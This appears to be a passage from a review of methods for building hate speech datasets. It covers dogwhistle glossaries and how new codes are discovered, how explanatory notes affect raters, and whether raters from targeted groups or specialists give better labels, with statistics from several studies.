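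In an early trial on sentences that two team members had labelled by hand, about 96 percent of the sentences the method marked as coded really were. This share, called precision, fell to 85.3 percent when the team checked 400 of the finished examples. Some of the errors were dogwhistles used with a meaning missing from the glossary. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as a coded reference to Muslims, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals who support gay and transgender rights. Counting such cases as correct raises precision to 89.4 percent.

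Most of the remaining errors were sentences by people discussing or criticising the coded meaning. In 2001 Representative Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared the American campaign against terrorism would become "a war against Islam", and GPT-4 counted this as a dogwhistle. If the 400 are typical, the dataset contains roughly 1,750 errors, most of them of this kind. A builder who used the whole dataset as examples of hate would teach a model to flag some of the people who object to hate.

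The definitions came from the glossary's sources, GPT-4 classified each use as coded or not, and people checked about one example in forty. The method also misses some coded uses because it requires three matching answers, so the collection is a poor guide to how often people use a term innocently.

Kruk and colleagues also measured how well ordinary raters do without a glossary. They gave 62 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk 100 sentences, half of them with a dogwhistle. The workers correctly judged whether a sentence contained one 66.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They chose the right definition from seven options 47.3 percent of the time. All four language models in the study were more accurate than the workers. Labels from workers like these would often reflect ignorance of the codes, which is the best argument for telling raters what the codes mean.

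### Finding codes that are not yet on a list

Users drop a code once outsiders know it, so the most useful terms to add to a glossary would be those that nobody has recorded yet. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test of whether software can find such terms. The software gets a large set of posts and a fifth of the known dogwhistles in it, and has to find the rest. The test uses the Reddit posts from *Silent Signals*, about 300,000 posts from Gab (a social network popular with the far right), and 7 million tweets.

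Sasse and colleagues scored each system with a measure called F0.5, which combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of the missing terms that the system found:

F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R / (0.25 × P + R)

The formula gives precision more weight because a person has to check every suggestion. On a scale of 0 to 100, no older method scored above 6. The researchers' own system finds posts similar to those containing known dogwhistles, then extracts candidate terms from them. It scored 23 on the Reddit posts, all of which GPT-4 had judged to contain a dogwhistle, but only about 6 on Gab and 5 on Twitter. One version found 60 percent of the missing terms on Twitter, but more than 99 percent of its suggestions were wrong.

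No system found emoji codes, and recent terms such as "jogger" were hard to find. "Jogger" became a racist code in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man who was out running. On Gab, a version that filtered posts with a hate speech classifier mostly returned open slurs, as such filters also do when people use them to build datasets.

These systems used small models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But better models won't fix the problem with the answer key, which penalizes a system for discovering a real code that isn't listed. The key for Gab and Twitter is the glossary of Mendelsohn and colleagues, and the key for Reddit is the part of that glossary included in *Silent Signals*. Sasse and colleagues therefore had to examine new finds separately. Because all three projects rely on the same glossary, their agreement on a meaning is weaker support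 for it than it seems.

*IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025), a study of extremist vocabulary (not the similarly named study of reclaimed slurs), started from the posts instead. It collected 19.4 million posts up to November 2024 from two forums, the white supremacist Stormfront and the misogynist Incels. Software picked out the 3,050 words on each forum whose pattern of use suggested that they mattered to the group. A doctoral researcher in sociology who specialises in that group's rhetoric then read ten example posts for each word and accepted or rejected it. The experts accepted 1,401 words from Incels and 399 from Stormfront.

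The experts judged whether someone's use of a word in a neutral setting would make them more inclined to think that person belonged to the community. In McCready's formula, this amounts to judging whether members are more likely than other people to use the word. It is a good test of whether a word signals a persona, but it doesn't test whether the word is hateful. De Kock and colleagues point out that extremists also use their slang to discuss harmless subjects, so a builder who treated all 1,800 words as markers of hate would be misusing the list.

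Only one expert judged each forum's full list, which de Kock and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In a trial on 50 words per forum, the experts and one of the paper's authors agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 for one forum and 0.79 for the other. The experts also checked definitions written by a language model. For Incels, 44.7 percent were correct when the model was given only the word and a general description of in-group language, and 90.3 percent when it was also given fuller instructions and ten example posts. For Stormfront, whose users rely more on acronyms and symbols, 73.5 percent were correct with ten posts. Example posts can also mislead the model. "Apache" is part of a transphobic joke, but all ten posts selected for it were about actual helicopters.

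By late 2026 even this record is two years old. The most prominent hashtag in VOX-Pol's TikTok sample was #Agartha, which has been dominant only since autumn 2025. It is the name of a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth. Some of the posts about it also show the number 271, a reference to the false claim that only 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust. Decoding Antisemitism's *Decoding Hate* announces a forthcoming expert-built glossary as part of a permanent project to observe online hate.

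Exposing codes also has a downside, because software that finds bigots' coded vocabulary would find other people's too. Mendelsohn and colleagues note that people also write in code to get past authoritarian censors, and that marginalised groups do it for their own safety.

### When a code passes into general use

A glossary entry can also go out of date because people who don't know the hidden meaning start using the word. Benzoni (2026), in *Lexical laundering*, describes this process for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism. The data consist of about 305,000 posts from more than 15 platforms, collected between September 2025 and March 2026. Researchers at the institute supplied roughly 1,000 keywords, and a language model judged each matching post against the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism. The model performed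 well against hand-coded samples, but its labels depend on the definition the institute chose. VOX-Pol used a different definition, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable.

Benzoni orders four examples by how widely they have spread. Compounds made with a homophobic slur have mostly stayed on 4chan, an anonymous message board, because nobody could mistake them for harmless slang. "Gorillion", a word used to mock the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust, stayed on forums for years, then spread rapidly on X from October 2023, as the war in Gaza began.

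"Goyslop" joins a Hebrew and Yiddish word for non-Jews to "slop", and comes from a conspiracy theory that Jewish elites push unhealthy food on everyone else. Health and wellness creators later began using it, one of them in 37 videos within six months. Some users still state the conspiracy theory explicitly, while others just mean junk food and, according to Benzoni, have little idea where the word came from. Others now apply it to reality television or gambling apps.

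The suffix "-maxxing" has moved furthest from its original use. It began on incel forums and now means little more than "optimising", but extremists have started attaching it to antisemitic words, so it is acquiring hostile uses again.

Suppose a teenager posts that the school canteen serves goyslop. The teenager probably means to complain about lunch. The code's audience would read the post as repeating a story about Jews, and a Jewish classmate who knows the word may well feel targeted. A note on the word's origin would help a rater understand all three readings, but the rater still wouldn't know which one to record. The share of users who don't know the coded meaning also changes from month to month, so a note that was accurate in 2023 could mislead a rater in 2026.

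### What raters are told about meaning

In a 2024 experiment, researchers added background information to posts that raters would label for hate speech, explaining terms that general raters were less likely to know. They compared the labels of people who belonged to the group targeted by the hate speech with those of people who didn't, before and after adding the information. Agreement between the two groups rose by up to 11.3 percent on average because the outside raters' labels moved closer to those of the target-group raters.

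That movement suggests that part of the original gap came from missing knowledge that a sentence or two of explanation could supply. The gain is modest, though, and "up to" means it is the largest of the averages. It is also hard to interpret. An outside rater who learns that a word is a known term of abuse may understand the post better, or may just conclude that the researchers expect the answer "hateful", and either would increase agreement between the groups.

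Munir and colleagues' chatbot conversations, which gave raters no facts about the posts, had the opposite effect on agreement. A definition gives all raters the same information, while reflecting on personal experience brings out their differences.

Information can also make raters more lenient. Sap and colleagues (2019) studied tweets in African American English, which hate speech datasets tended to label as toxic more often than other tweets. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) recounts that models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive. But when Sap and colleagues told annotators which dialect a tweet was probably in, they became significantly less likely to call it offensive.

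Sabadin and colleagues conclude that part of the bias comes from the labelling and not from the tweets. That seems right, since the words stayed the same and only the raters' information changed. It is less clear why that information affected the ratings. Knowing a tweet's dialect may have helped raters see that a phrase was ordinary in that dialect. It may also have made them wary of seeming prejudiced, in which case some could have excused abusive tweets. Checking this would require testing whether raters who are told the dialect still flag tweets that its own speakers consider offensive.

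A dialect label, or a line saying that the author is gay, helps raters judge reclaimed language. Raters need a definition to recognise "271", but that definition won't help them judge an affectionate insult. Suvarna and colleagues added the surrounding conversation, which can give raters some information about both the speaker and the meaning of a term.

### Asking for an opinion or imposing a rule

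Instructions also tell raters what to do with their knowledge. Röttger and colleagues (2022) distinguish descriptive instructions, under which raters give their personal views, from prescriptive instructions, under which they all apply one rule. Disagreement under descriptive instructions is part of what the builder wants to record, but under prescriptive instructions it means that someone has misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear.

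*HateDay* is a strict example of the prescriptive approach. Its 36 annotators had to follow extensive guidelines describing the project's categories of hate speech. The researchers first trained them on batches of 100 posts, repeating the exercise until agreement reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.7.

Training may not lead raters to agree on the right answer for a coded post. The practice posts in *HateDay* came from existing hate speech datasets, many of which are likely to have used keyword filters, so the raters probably practised mostly on open abuse. Rules about attacks on a group also don't help a rater who doesn't recognise that a post refers to a group.

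A builder therefore has two separate choices to make, and the meaning of disagreement depends on both:

| | Raters get no note on the code | Raters get a note on the code |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters give their own view** | Disagreement may come from ignorance or from judgement | Disagreement comes mostly from judgement |
| **Raters apply a set rule** | Raters may agree because they all missed the code | Disagreement is mostly about whether this use is coded, or about what the rule means |

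Many builders ask for raters' own views without a note explaining a term's coded meaning, which produces labels that nobody can interpret later. Asking each rater whether they knew the term would let builders separate the informed answers from the others.

No note can settle a difference of judgement like the one between Krugman and Hazony. A rule can still produce a single label, for example by requiring raters to count any use of a listed term next to an attack on elites. The raters would then agree because whoever wrote the rule had decided for them, and people could still dispute that decision. Developers make the same kind of decision when they give a model a written policy.

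### When a glossary makes raters see too much

Most words on a list of dogwhistles carry their ordinary meaning most of the time. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the ordinary meanings of their terms may be more common than the coded ones, citing "bankers" and "the Federal Reserve" as examples. The larger projects support this warning. GPT-4 kept about 17 percent of the matches in *Silent Signals*, though its strict rule will have excluded some coded uses. Benzoni reports that only 30 to 50 percent of keyword matches were relevant, even with a list that specialists had refined for years.

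As a hypothetical example, suppose a term appears in 1,000 posts and 170 of those uses are coded. Without a note explaining the coded meaning, raters recognise 20 percent of the coded uses and wrongly flag 2 percent of the ordinary ones, giving 34 correct "harmful" labels and about 17 false ones. With the note, they recognise 90 percent of the coded uses but also become suspicious and flag 30 percent of the ordinary ones, giving 153 correct labels and 249 false ones. They find more than four times as many coded uses, but most of their "harmful" labels are now wrong.

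A builder who looked only at agreement could miss this problem, because raters who all distrust the same word agree with one another. The 2024 experiment measured agreement, so its result doesn't rule the problem out. A fair test of a note would include many ordinary uses of the term and compare how many of them raters flag before and after reading the note.

The glossary could also lead raters to mislabel posts by the people it is supposed to protect. It includes "goy," a Yiddish word that antisemites took over as a signal to one another, and "baby mama," which came from African American English before it became a racist dogwhistle. A rater who has learned only the hostile meaning may flag a Jewish writer's joke or a Black woman's post about her own family, so the attempt to prevent missed harm would cause amplified harm.

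A more careful note would describe both the ordinary and the coded use, with examples of each and the date someone last checked them. The task could then ask separately whether the post uses the coded meaning and whether it is harmful. Separate answers would let the builder see whether raters disagree about the meaning or the harm, and would make it easy for raters to say that a post about bankers refers only to bankers.

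## Recruiting raters from the targeted group

Instead of explaining a term to outside raters in a note, a dataset builder can hire raters from the targeted group, who may already know the term and who have a stake in the label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* argues for doing this at the start, because three later changes to its models failed to restore accuracy on disputed posts. Builders seldom say whether they have recruited this way. Of the 135 hate speech datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, only six report raters' sexual orientation, and seven report their earlier experience with the subject, social media or online abuse.

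Four studies did recruit from target groups, and each makes a different comparison:

| Study | Texts | Raters | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues | 25,500 comments from news sites | Three pools, with five people from each pool per comment | Members against outsiders |
| Dorn and colleagues | 109 tweet templates filled with slurs | Six gender-queer people | The same text by a member and by an outsider |
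| Suvarna and colleagues | 6,822 machine-written posts | 828 crowd workers, with three members and three outsiders per post | Members against outsiders, with and without a conversation |
| Chance and colleagues | 300 posts containing slurs | 21 people from the communities concerned | Members against one another |

### How far members and outsiders differ

Goyal and colleagues took comments from the Civil Comments archive. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and a third mentioned neither. An outside company recruited Americans aged 18 to 35 and sorted those who did best on a screening test into three pools: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each comment received ratings from five people in each pool, for a total of 382,500 annotations.

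On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic (the probability of doing so divided by the probability of not doing so) were 0.957 times the LGBTQ pool's and did not differ significantly from the African American pool's. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.714 times the African American pool's. But the control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to see an insult.

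Average ratings can hide disagreements that cancel out. One commenter wrote sarcastically that a suspect was "not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist". Every control rater called this toxic and no African American rater did, presumably because they took it as a complaint about racism. Another commenter remarked that a news story had not mentioned that the killer was black and the victims white, which all of the African American raters and none of the control raters called toxic. The second comment contains no slur and no explicit claim, so its harm depends on what the reader thinks the commenter is hinting at.

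Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest gaps. More generally, for about 12 percent of comments, the control pool's average on a four-point toxicity scale differed from each of the other pools' by at least one point. Of those comments, 71 percent mentioned one of the identities, compared with about 49 percent of the comments on which the averages matched exactly.

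The 12 percent figure needs a baseline, which the study doesn't give. Two groups of five people from the same pool would also differ by a full point on some comments by chance. This would happen about 11 percent of the time if scores for a comment typically had a standard deviation of one point, and about 5 percent if it were 0.8. Comments about identity may also cause more disagreement among both members and outsiders. The study is therefore better evidence that identity affects ratings than of how often it does.

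Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders flagged more than members did for several groups, but less for Asians. Random variation can't easily explain this lopsided pattern, because it should produce missed harm and amplified harm about equally often. The two kinds of disagreement were closer to balanced for Latino, Mexican and Muslim targets. The researchers suggest that Americans have become especially sensitive to prejudice against some groups, which would fit the pattern, but they didn't test this explanation.

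The two studies seem to conflict over LGBTQ people, but they asked raters different questions. Goyal and colleagues' control pool was slightly less likely than the LGBTQ pool to call a comment toxic, while Suvarna and colleagues' outsiders were more likely than LGBTQ+ raters to flag a post. Goyal and colleagues asked whether a comment was rude enough to make someone leave a discussion, and their result averages over all the comments, most of which weren't about LGBTQ people. Suvarna and colleagues asked outsiders to predict the target group's reaction, and someone who isn't sure how gay people would react may flag a post to be safe.

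Suvarna and colleagues also tested the effect of context. The original posts came from ToxiGen, an earlier collection of machine-written statements about minorities. For each post, the language model GPT-4o wrote a preceding comment and a reply, once for a hostile thread and once for a harmless one. Raters saw the post first on its own and later with a conversation around it. The conversation brought members' and outsiders' ratings closer together on posts about Asian and Black people but pushed them further apart for the other six groups, mostly because missed harm increased. Perhaps a longer text contains more hints that only members notice.

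A machine wrote both the posts and the threads, so there is no real speaker whose meaning a rater could get right or wrong. Suvarna and colleagues acknowledge that real threads are also longer and refer to things outside the thread. The direction of the disagreements is probably more trustworthy than their exact size.

### How much depends on the author

In those two studies, raters judged texts without knowing who had written them. Dorn and colleagues instead had gender-queer raters judge each text twice, once as if a member of the group had written it and once as if an outsider had. The texts were all templates drawn from uses of slurs that seemed harmless but that a toxicity classifier had scored as highly toxic. The raters called 15.5 percent of the uses harmful when they assumed the author was a member and 82.4 percent when they assumed an outsider.

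The instructions caused part of this gap. Dorn and colleagues gave raters a definition of harm with eleven criteria, and nine of them, including using a slur pejoratively and attacking a minority, applied only to authors from outside the group. A rater who followed the definition would therefore have excused most group members whatever they said.

The raters still used some judgement of their own. They were more lenient towards outsiders who quoted a slur, discussed it or argued against someone else's use of it. When they did call a member's post harmful, it was mostly because the member had applied the slur to other people.

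Chance and colleagues asked a similar question without giving raters a definition that contained the answer. Across all three slurs, about 32 percent of their raters' answers favoured having a moderation system report a post if a member of the targeted group had written it, and 56 percent if an outsider had. The gap is 24 points, compared with 67 in the study by Dorn and colleagues. The two studies differ in their posts as well as their instructions, since Chance and colleagues deliberately included some posts that a classifier had scored as highly toxic and some that it had scored as harmless. But the author's identity still affected raters' answers when nobody had told them it should.

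Moderators rarely know this about an author. Software could try to guess it from the author's other posts, but Chance and colleagues oppose that because it would support surveillance.

### What models learn from different raters

If members and outsiders read posts differently, models trained on their labels might behave differently too. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate classifier on each of the three pools' ratings and tested them on existing datasets. They scored each classifier by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

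| Model | Synthetic sentences | HateCheck | Civil Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the control pool | 0.973 | 0.746 | 0.903 |
| Trained on the LGBTQ pool | 0.987 | 0.792 | 0.869 |
| Trained on the African American pool | 0.972 | 0.709 | 0.914 |
| Perspective API, for comparison | 0.994 | 0.664 | 0.974 |

No pool's labels produced the best model on every test. The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did best on HateCheck and worst on Civil Comments. The test answers came from other raters, who hadn't been chosen for their identity, so a model that had correctly learned how LGBTQ people read a comment could lose points for it.

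A narrower test measured how much each model confused harmless sentences containing a word such as "gay" or "Muslim" with toxic sentences that didn't contain that word. Training on the LGBTQ pool's ratings reduced this confusion for "queer", "homosexual" and "Muslim", and slightly for "gay". Training on the African American pool's ratings reduced it for "Muslim" but increased it for "gay" and "queer", so recruiting raters from one minority doesn't make a model fairer to every minority.

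Suvarna and colleagues tested models against the target-group raters' labels. Perspective API agreed with those labels on 58.6 percent of posts, OpenAI's moderation tool on 63.6 percent, and the best general-purpose model in the test, o4-mini, on 69.7 percent. About 40 percent of the posts in the dataset are toxic, so a tool that labeled every post harmless would score about 60 percent. A small Llama model scored 64.3 percent before extra training and 75.2 percent after training on the target-group labels. Most models did worse when posts came with a conversation.

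About three quarters of this improvement came from training on labels for this kind of post, whoever wrote them, although the paper presents it as support for community labels. When Suvarna and colleagues trained the same Llama model on the outsiders' labels, it scored 72.3 percent, and when they trained it on a majority vote of both groups, it scored 74.9. The gap between target-group labels and the mixed vote was two posts in a test set of 669. The test also used target-group labels as its answer key, which should have favoured the model trained on them. Labels from members probably help a little here, but a larger test would have to confirm it.

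For reclaimed slurs, existing tools failed much more clearly. Dorn and colleagues tested Perspective API, another toxicity classifier and three language models. When the author of a post was a member of the targeted group, no model's precision exceeded 0.40, so at least six in ten of the posts each model flagged were harmless according to the gender-queer raters. Telling the language models that the author was a member helped little. Showing them four worked examples helped more, and Llama 2's precision more than doubled.

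The models' scores also depended on particular words. The slur a sentence contained explained at most 5 percent of the variation in the raters' judgements, but at least 19 percent of the variation in the language models' scores when the models got no information about the author. All three language models date from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Chance and colleagues found that Perspective API in effect scores posts containing the n-word as if the writers were not Black. They compared its score for each of 300 posts with the share of Black raters who wanted the post reported. The average gap was 0.42 when raters supposed that the writer was Black and only 0.14 when they supposed the writer was not. One of the largest gaps was for a line paraphrasing a song by the rapper Noname. A later audit of moderation systems reuses the posts.

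### Disagreement among members

Chance and colleagues' raters agreed little on any question. They agreed most on whether a slur was used in a derogatory way, with an alpha of 0.19 to 0.33 depending on the slur. They agreed much less, at 0.05 to 0.18, on what kind of reclamation a post contained, if any. Some raters said they couldn't imagine certain posts as friendly.

The researchers interviewed seven of the raters, and their answers suggest where the differences come from. One trans interviewee, though part of the LGBTQIA+ community, didn't use the f-word because it seemed to belong to gay men who aren't trans. An interviewee who grew up in Nigeria had heard other slurs more often than the n-word. Others said they first heard the b-word as an insult and only later, at college or on social media, heard women use it among themselves. Raters who report the same identity on a screening form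 can therefore have quite different experiences of the same word.

Missing context added to the disagreement. One post joked that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One reader connected it with Beyoncé, whose 2016 album is called *Lemonade*, and another thought it was nonsense, so they labeled its context in opposite ways. Several f-word posts were about cigarettes, and at least one b-word post was about a dog.

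Dorn and colleagues also recruited through Queer in AI, but their raters agreed strongly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 for posts by members and 0.60 for posts by outsiders. These raters seem to have agreed more because they had a detailed definition to apply, whereas Chance and colleagues gave no training and asked for each person's opinion on what they would want a moderation system to do. The raters themselves were probably not much more united. Dorn and colleagues also removed 88 items that one rater had labelled "harmful" and the other "not harmful", so their finished dataset makes the community look more united than it was.

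Low agreement doesn't make an average useless. If *r* is the reliability of a single rater, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the average of *k* raters:

reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Reliability here means roughly how closely the averages would match those of a second panel of the same size, and alpha approximates *r*. When Chance and colleagues asked whether to report a group member's post, alpha was between 0.17 and 0.20 for each slur. At that level, a panel of three has a reliability of only about 0.4, and reaching 0.8 would take 16 to 20 raters. Suvarna and colleagues had three raters from each side and report alphas of 0.30 to 0.47, depending on the group a post is about. Reaching 0.8 with those alphas would take five to ten raters.

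More raters would give a builder a more reliable estimate of what a community thinks, but they can't create a consensus. If 60 percent of gay men accept a post and 40 percent want it removed, a panel of a thousand gay men will split in about the same way.

### Should members' labels be the gold standard?

Suvarna and colleagues argue that group members' labels should be the "gold standard", meaning the answers developers use to train and test everything else. Chance and colleagues reply that belonging to a community isn't enough to make someone's labels a reliable standard. Christina Chance worked on both papers, so the reply is more a rethinking of the same method than a clash between rival camps.

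The case for the gold standard rests partly on the standpoint argument and partly on who is harmed by mistakes. If a tool removes a gay man's greeting to a friend, he is the one who loses the post. The outsiders' amplified harm is also a practical reason to use raters from the group. A builder who relies on a general crowd will probably flag too much for some groups and too little for others, and nobody will notice unless the builder has asked members. Similarly, Goyal and colleagues argue that the people who labelled today's standard test datasets in effect decide which model counts as the best, and most of them were ordinary crowd workers.

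Chance and colleagues' evidence against it is thin in some respects. Six people rated the f-word posts, six the n-word posts and nine the b-word posts. The team recruited them through networks for AI researchers, partly to keep education and knowledge of the field similar, so the sample can't show how common any view is in the wider community. The raters saw the posts without the author, thread or picture, and would probably have disagreed less with that context. The team also chose reclaimed slurs, which are about the hardest case for agreement. Members of a targeted group might agree much more about a post that says Muslims are terrorists.

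But the sample is large enough to support the most important claim, that members of a community can't simply stand in for one another. Showing this only requires finding well-informed members who disagree, and the study found plenty. If a similar sample of researchers had all agreed, that would have been much weaker evidence of consensus. Suvarna and colleagues concede that an average for a demographic group doesn't capture the range of views within it.

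In their own sample, the Jewish raters were 90 percent male and all white, and the Black raters were almost 97 percent Christian. A label meant to record what Jews think of a post may mostly record what white Jewish men on one crowdwork site think.

The method works poorly for people who belong to several groups. Goyal and colleagues put each rater into only one pool and asked the recruiting company to limit the overlap, so that no more than 6.75 percent of the African American pool would also be LGBTQ. This kept the groups distinct for comparison, but it also limited how much the researchers could learn from Black gay raters, who may be the best judges of posts about Black gay people. In Chance and colleagues' study, a rater labelling the b-word didn't feel comfortable judging posts that also contained slurs for groups the rater didn't belong to.

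Members' labels are therefore the best available evidence of how members interpret a post, so a builder who wants to know that should ask them first. But the labels are a poor basis for concluding that a post has one correct label, especially when only three people provided them.

### Belonging to a group and knowing a code

The four studies dealt mainly with reclaimed slurs, comments about minorities and open generalisations, and none tested whether raters recognised a dogwhistle. Group members have an obvious advantage in understanding their own group's coded language. Similarly, *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found that members and outsiders differed significantly in how often they saw sadness, disgust or love in African American English tweets containing profanity.

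Hostile codes are used by people whom the targeted group has good reason to avoid. A Jewish rater may know well what antisemitism feels like and still not know that "271" refers to Holocaust denial. That knowledge comes from reading certain forums, or reading about them, and a screening question about religion doesn't measure it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of Jewish raters and 10 percent of other raters know a code. In a panel of three, a majority will recognise it about 22 percent of the time if the raters are Jewish and about 3 percent of the time if they are not. Recruiting Jewish raters makes recognition far more likely, but the label is still wrong almost four times out of five.

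The closest test of how well members of a targeted group recognise coded hostility is *TIDEs* (Lameiro, Dunagan and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of transphobic posts from YouTube, Reddit, Tumblr and Truth Social. Some of the posts come from self-described feminists, whose hostility to trans people can be subtle. Earlier research had found that Perspective API recognised such hostility only slightly better than chance. Four trans and non-binary raters labelled the posts, and a model trained on their labels reached an F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, of 0.81.

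Lameiro and colleagues argue that trans people already do this kind of classification every day, because they have to work out which parts of the internet are safe for them. That is a good reason to think these raters understood the coded language. But the team also wrote a codebook and held meetings to reach a consensus, so it is hard to separate what the raters already knew from what they learned during the project. Comparing them with outsiders who had used the same codebook would show how much belonging to the targeted group contributed.

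Meetings let a rater who recognises a code explain it to the others before anyone counts votes. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) also had raters consult one another on hate speech labels, and reports that this helped them understand each other's interpretations. But a confident rater can persuade the others, and if the builder keeps only the agreed label, nobody can tell whether the group learned a fact or gave in. Recording each person's label before and after the meeting would show who changed theirs.

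### Activists and specialists

A builder could look for people who have studied a code instead of assuming that members of the targeted group know it. Waseem (2016), in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, compared feminist and anti-racist activists with ordinary crowd workers on 6,909 tweets. The activists labelled about 15 percent of the tweets racist, sexist or both, compared with about 26 percent by the crowd's majority vote. Knowing more about hate speech apparently made people less likely to see it, which is some evidence against the worry that experts find prejudice everywhere.

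The comparison has limits. Activists could skip tweets they weren't confident about, and the crowd never saw those tweets, so the hardest cases dropped out. Waseem also treated all the activists as one rater to protect their privacy, so nobody can check how often they disagreed with one another. And because the study measured the crowd against the activists' labels, it shows that the two groups differed but not which was right.

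When crowd workers all agreed, their labels matched the activists' well, with a kappa of 0.70, compared with 0.34 for the crowd's majority vote. Waseem therefore suggested saving the experts' time by sending them mainly the tweets the crowd disagreed on. This is sensible for open abuse, but it would fail for a dogwhistle that every crowd worker missed, because they would all label the post harmless and it would not be sent to an expert who could recognise the code.

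Goyal and colleagues decided against using activists as raters because they are hard to recruit in large numbers. Instead, they used identity and lived experience as a stand-in for expertise, and crowdwork companies can supply many raters with the relevant backgrounds. They cite Davidson and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on expert labels flagged tweets in Black-aligned language as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in white-aligned language. A feminist activist who knows a lot about sexism may not know much about how Black women talk to their friends.

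"Expert" has also meant very different things. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* lists activists, content moderators, doctoral students in linguistics and language-technology researchers among the people earlier projects hired as experts. Only some of them would have special knowledge of extremist slang.

General training in language isn't a substitute for recruiting raters from the targeted group. In *Annotating Hate Speech Towards Identity Groups*, Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025) had five linguistics-trained students label 798 tweets that earlier researchers had classed as implicitly abusive. The students wrote their own guidelines, discussed general problems between rounds, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.54. Many of the tweets that divided them most were replies to a conversation they couldn't see, and their shared guidelines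 couldn't supply the missing facts.

Specialists in extremism, such as the doctoral researchers who vetted forum vocabulary for de Kock and colleagues, are a better choice for establishing what a code means, but not for deciding how much offence is too much. A builder could ask specialists whether a post uses the code, tell target-group raters the answer, and then ask those raters whether the post is harmful. None of the studies here compares members, activists and extremism specialists on the same coded posts, so the case for this arrangement rests on what each kind of rater is likely to know.

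### The burden on raters and their privacy

Recruiting from the target group means paying people to read abuse about themselves. Goyal and colleagues tried to limit this by ensuring that no more than about 30 percent of the comments had a Perspective API toxicity score above 0.6. They also gave raters a chatroom to discuss the task. The cap would protect raters much less in a dogwhistle project, because Perspective tends to give coded abuse lower scores, so a rater could spend the day reading antisemitic hints that scored too low to count toward the cap.

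Researchers differ in how much they pay raters and in what they report about pay. Goyal and colleagues relied on the recruiting company's assurance that raters got at least the local minimum wage. Suvarna and colleagues paid $16 an hour for tasks of about 25 minutes, and gave raters a warning beforehand and a guide to mental health resources. Chance and colleagues gave raters a $45 gift card for labelling 100 posts, with six required questions about each. If each post took two minutes, that would be $13.50 an hour. They gave raters about two weeks to finish and encouraged breaks.

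Of the 54 people who signed up for that study, 21 finished, a drop-out rate of 61.1 percent. The paper doesn't report why the others left, and some may just have been busy. But if the people most hurt by a slur are the most likely to drop out, the labels will make the community look more tolerant than it is, so supporting raters better may improve the data as well as being decent. Lameiro and colleagues make a similar argument for what they call "care-centered data practices", which include fair pay and close work with the raters throughout.

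Other researchers need to know who the raters were to check whose reading a label records, but a leaked list of raters' sexual orientations or religions could do serious harm. Goyal and colleagues let the recruiting company hold the personal information and received only pseudonymous ratings sorted by pool, so outsiders can study how the pools differ without learning who was in them. The researchers also told raters that they had been placed in a pool because of their identity.

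Raters' privacy is harder to protect when the panel is small. Dorn and colleagues used six raters from a single professional network, four of whom answered an optional demographic survey. The published summary gives those four raters' ages as 25 to 34 and describes one as "Black Latino Caribbean", which might be enough for a colleague to recognise that person. The other two didn't answer, so readers can't tell which of the slurs in the dataset, if any, target groups they belong to.

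## What rater demographics predict about safety judgements

To match raters to targets, a builder has to know which group each text is about, and with a dogwhistle somebody has to notice the target first. A builder can instead recruit a broad pool, record each rater's age, gender, ethnicity or country, have them all rate the same texts, and compare the groups afterwards. A text that one group flags and the others pass will then stand out even if nobody expected it to. This method depends on how much ratings differ between demographic groups.

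### Early evidence on beliefs and backgrounds

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 American crowd workers to rate 15 posts. Five expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English and five merely contained swear words. The workers also answered questions about their attitudes, including a standard scale of racist beliefs that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

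Workers who scored higher on the scale of racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57. They rated the posts in African American English as more racist, but the correlation was only 0.09. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures share, which is about a third in the first case and less than 1 percent in the second. In a follow-up with 571 posts and 173 raters, the result for anti-Black posts held up. For African American English, conservative politics predicted higher racism ratings more clearly than racist beliefs did.

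Raters' race predicted their judgements less well than their beliefs did. Black workers found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white workers did (3.85 against 3.59 out of 5), but the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they thought those posts were. They also didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found African American English, which surprised the researchers.

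The strong correlation is partly unsurprising. One of the anti-Black posts read "Where is white history month?", and a person who denies that racial inequality exists has little reason to find that racist. These raters presumably understood the post as well as other raters but judged it differently.

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examined whose judgements existing datasets match. Volunteers from 87 countries gave 16,299 ratings of 300 posts from a hate speech dataset and 300 statements about acceptable behaviour. The hate speech dataset's labels correlated at 0.69 with the average ratings of white volunteers, 0.56 with those of Black volunteers and 0.43 with those of Latino volunteers. The correlation was 0.70 for native English speakers and 0.46 for everyone else.

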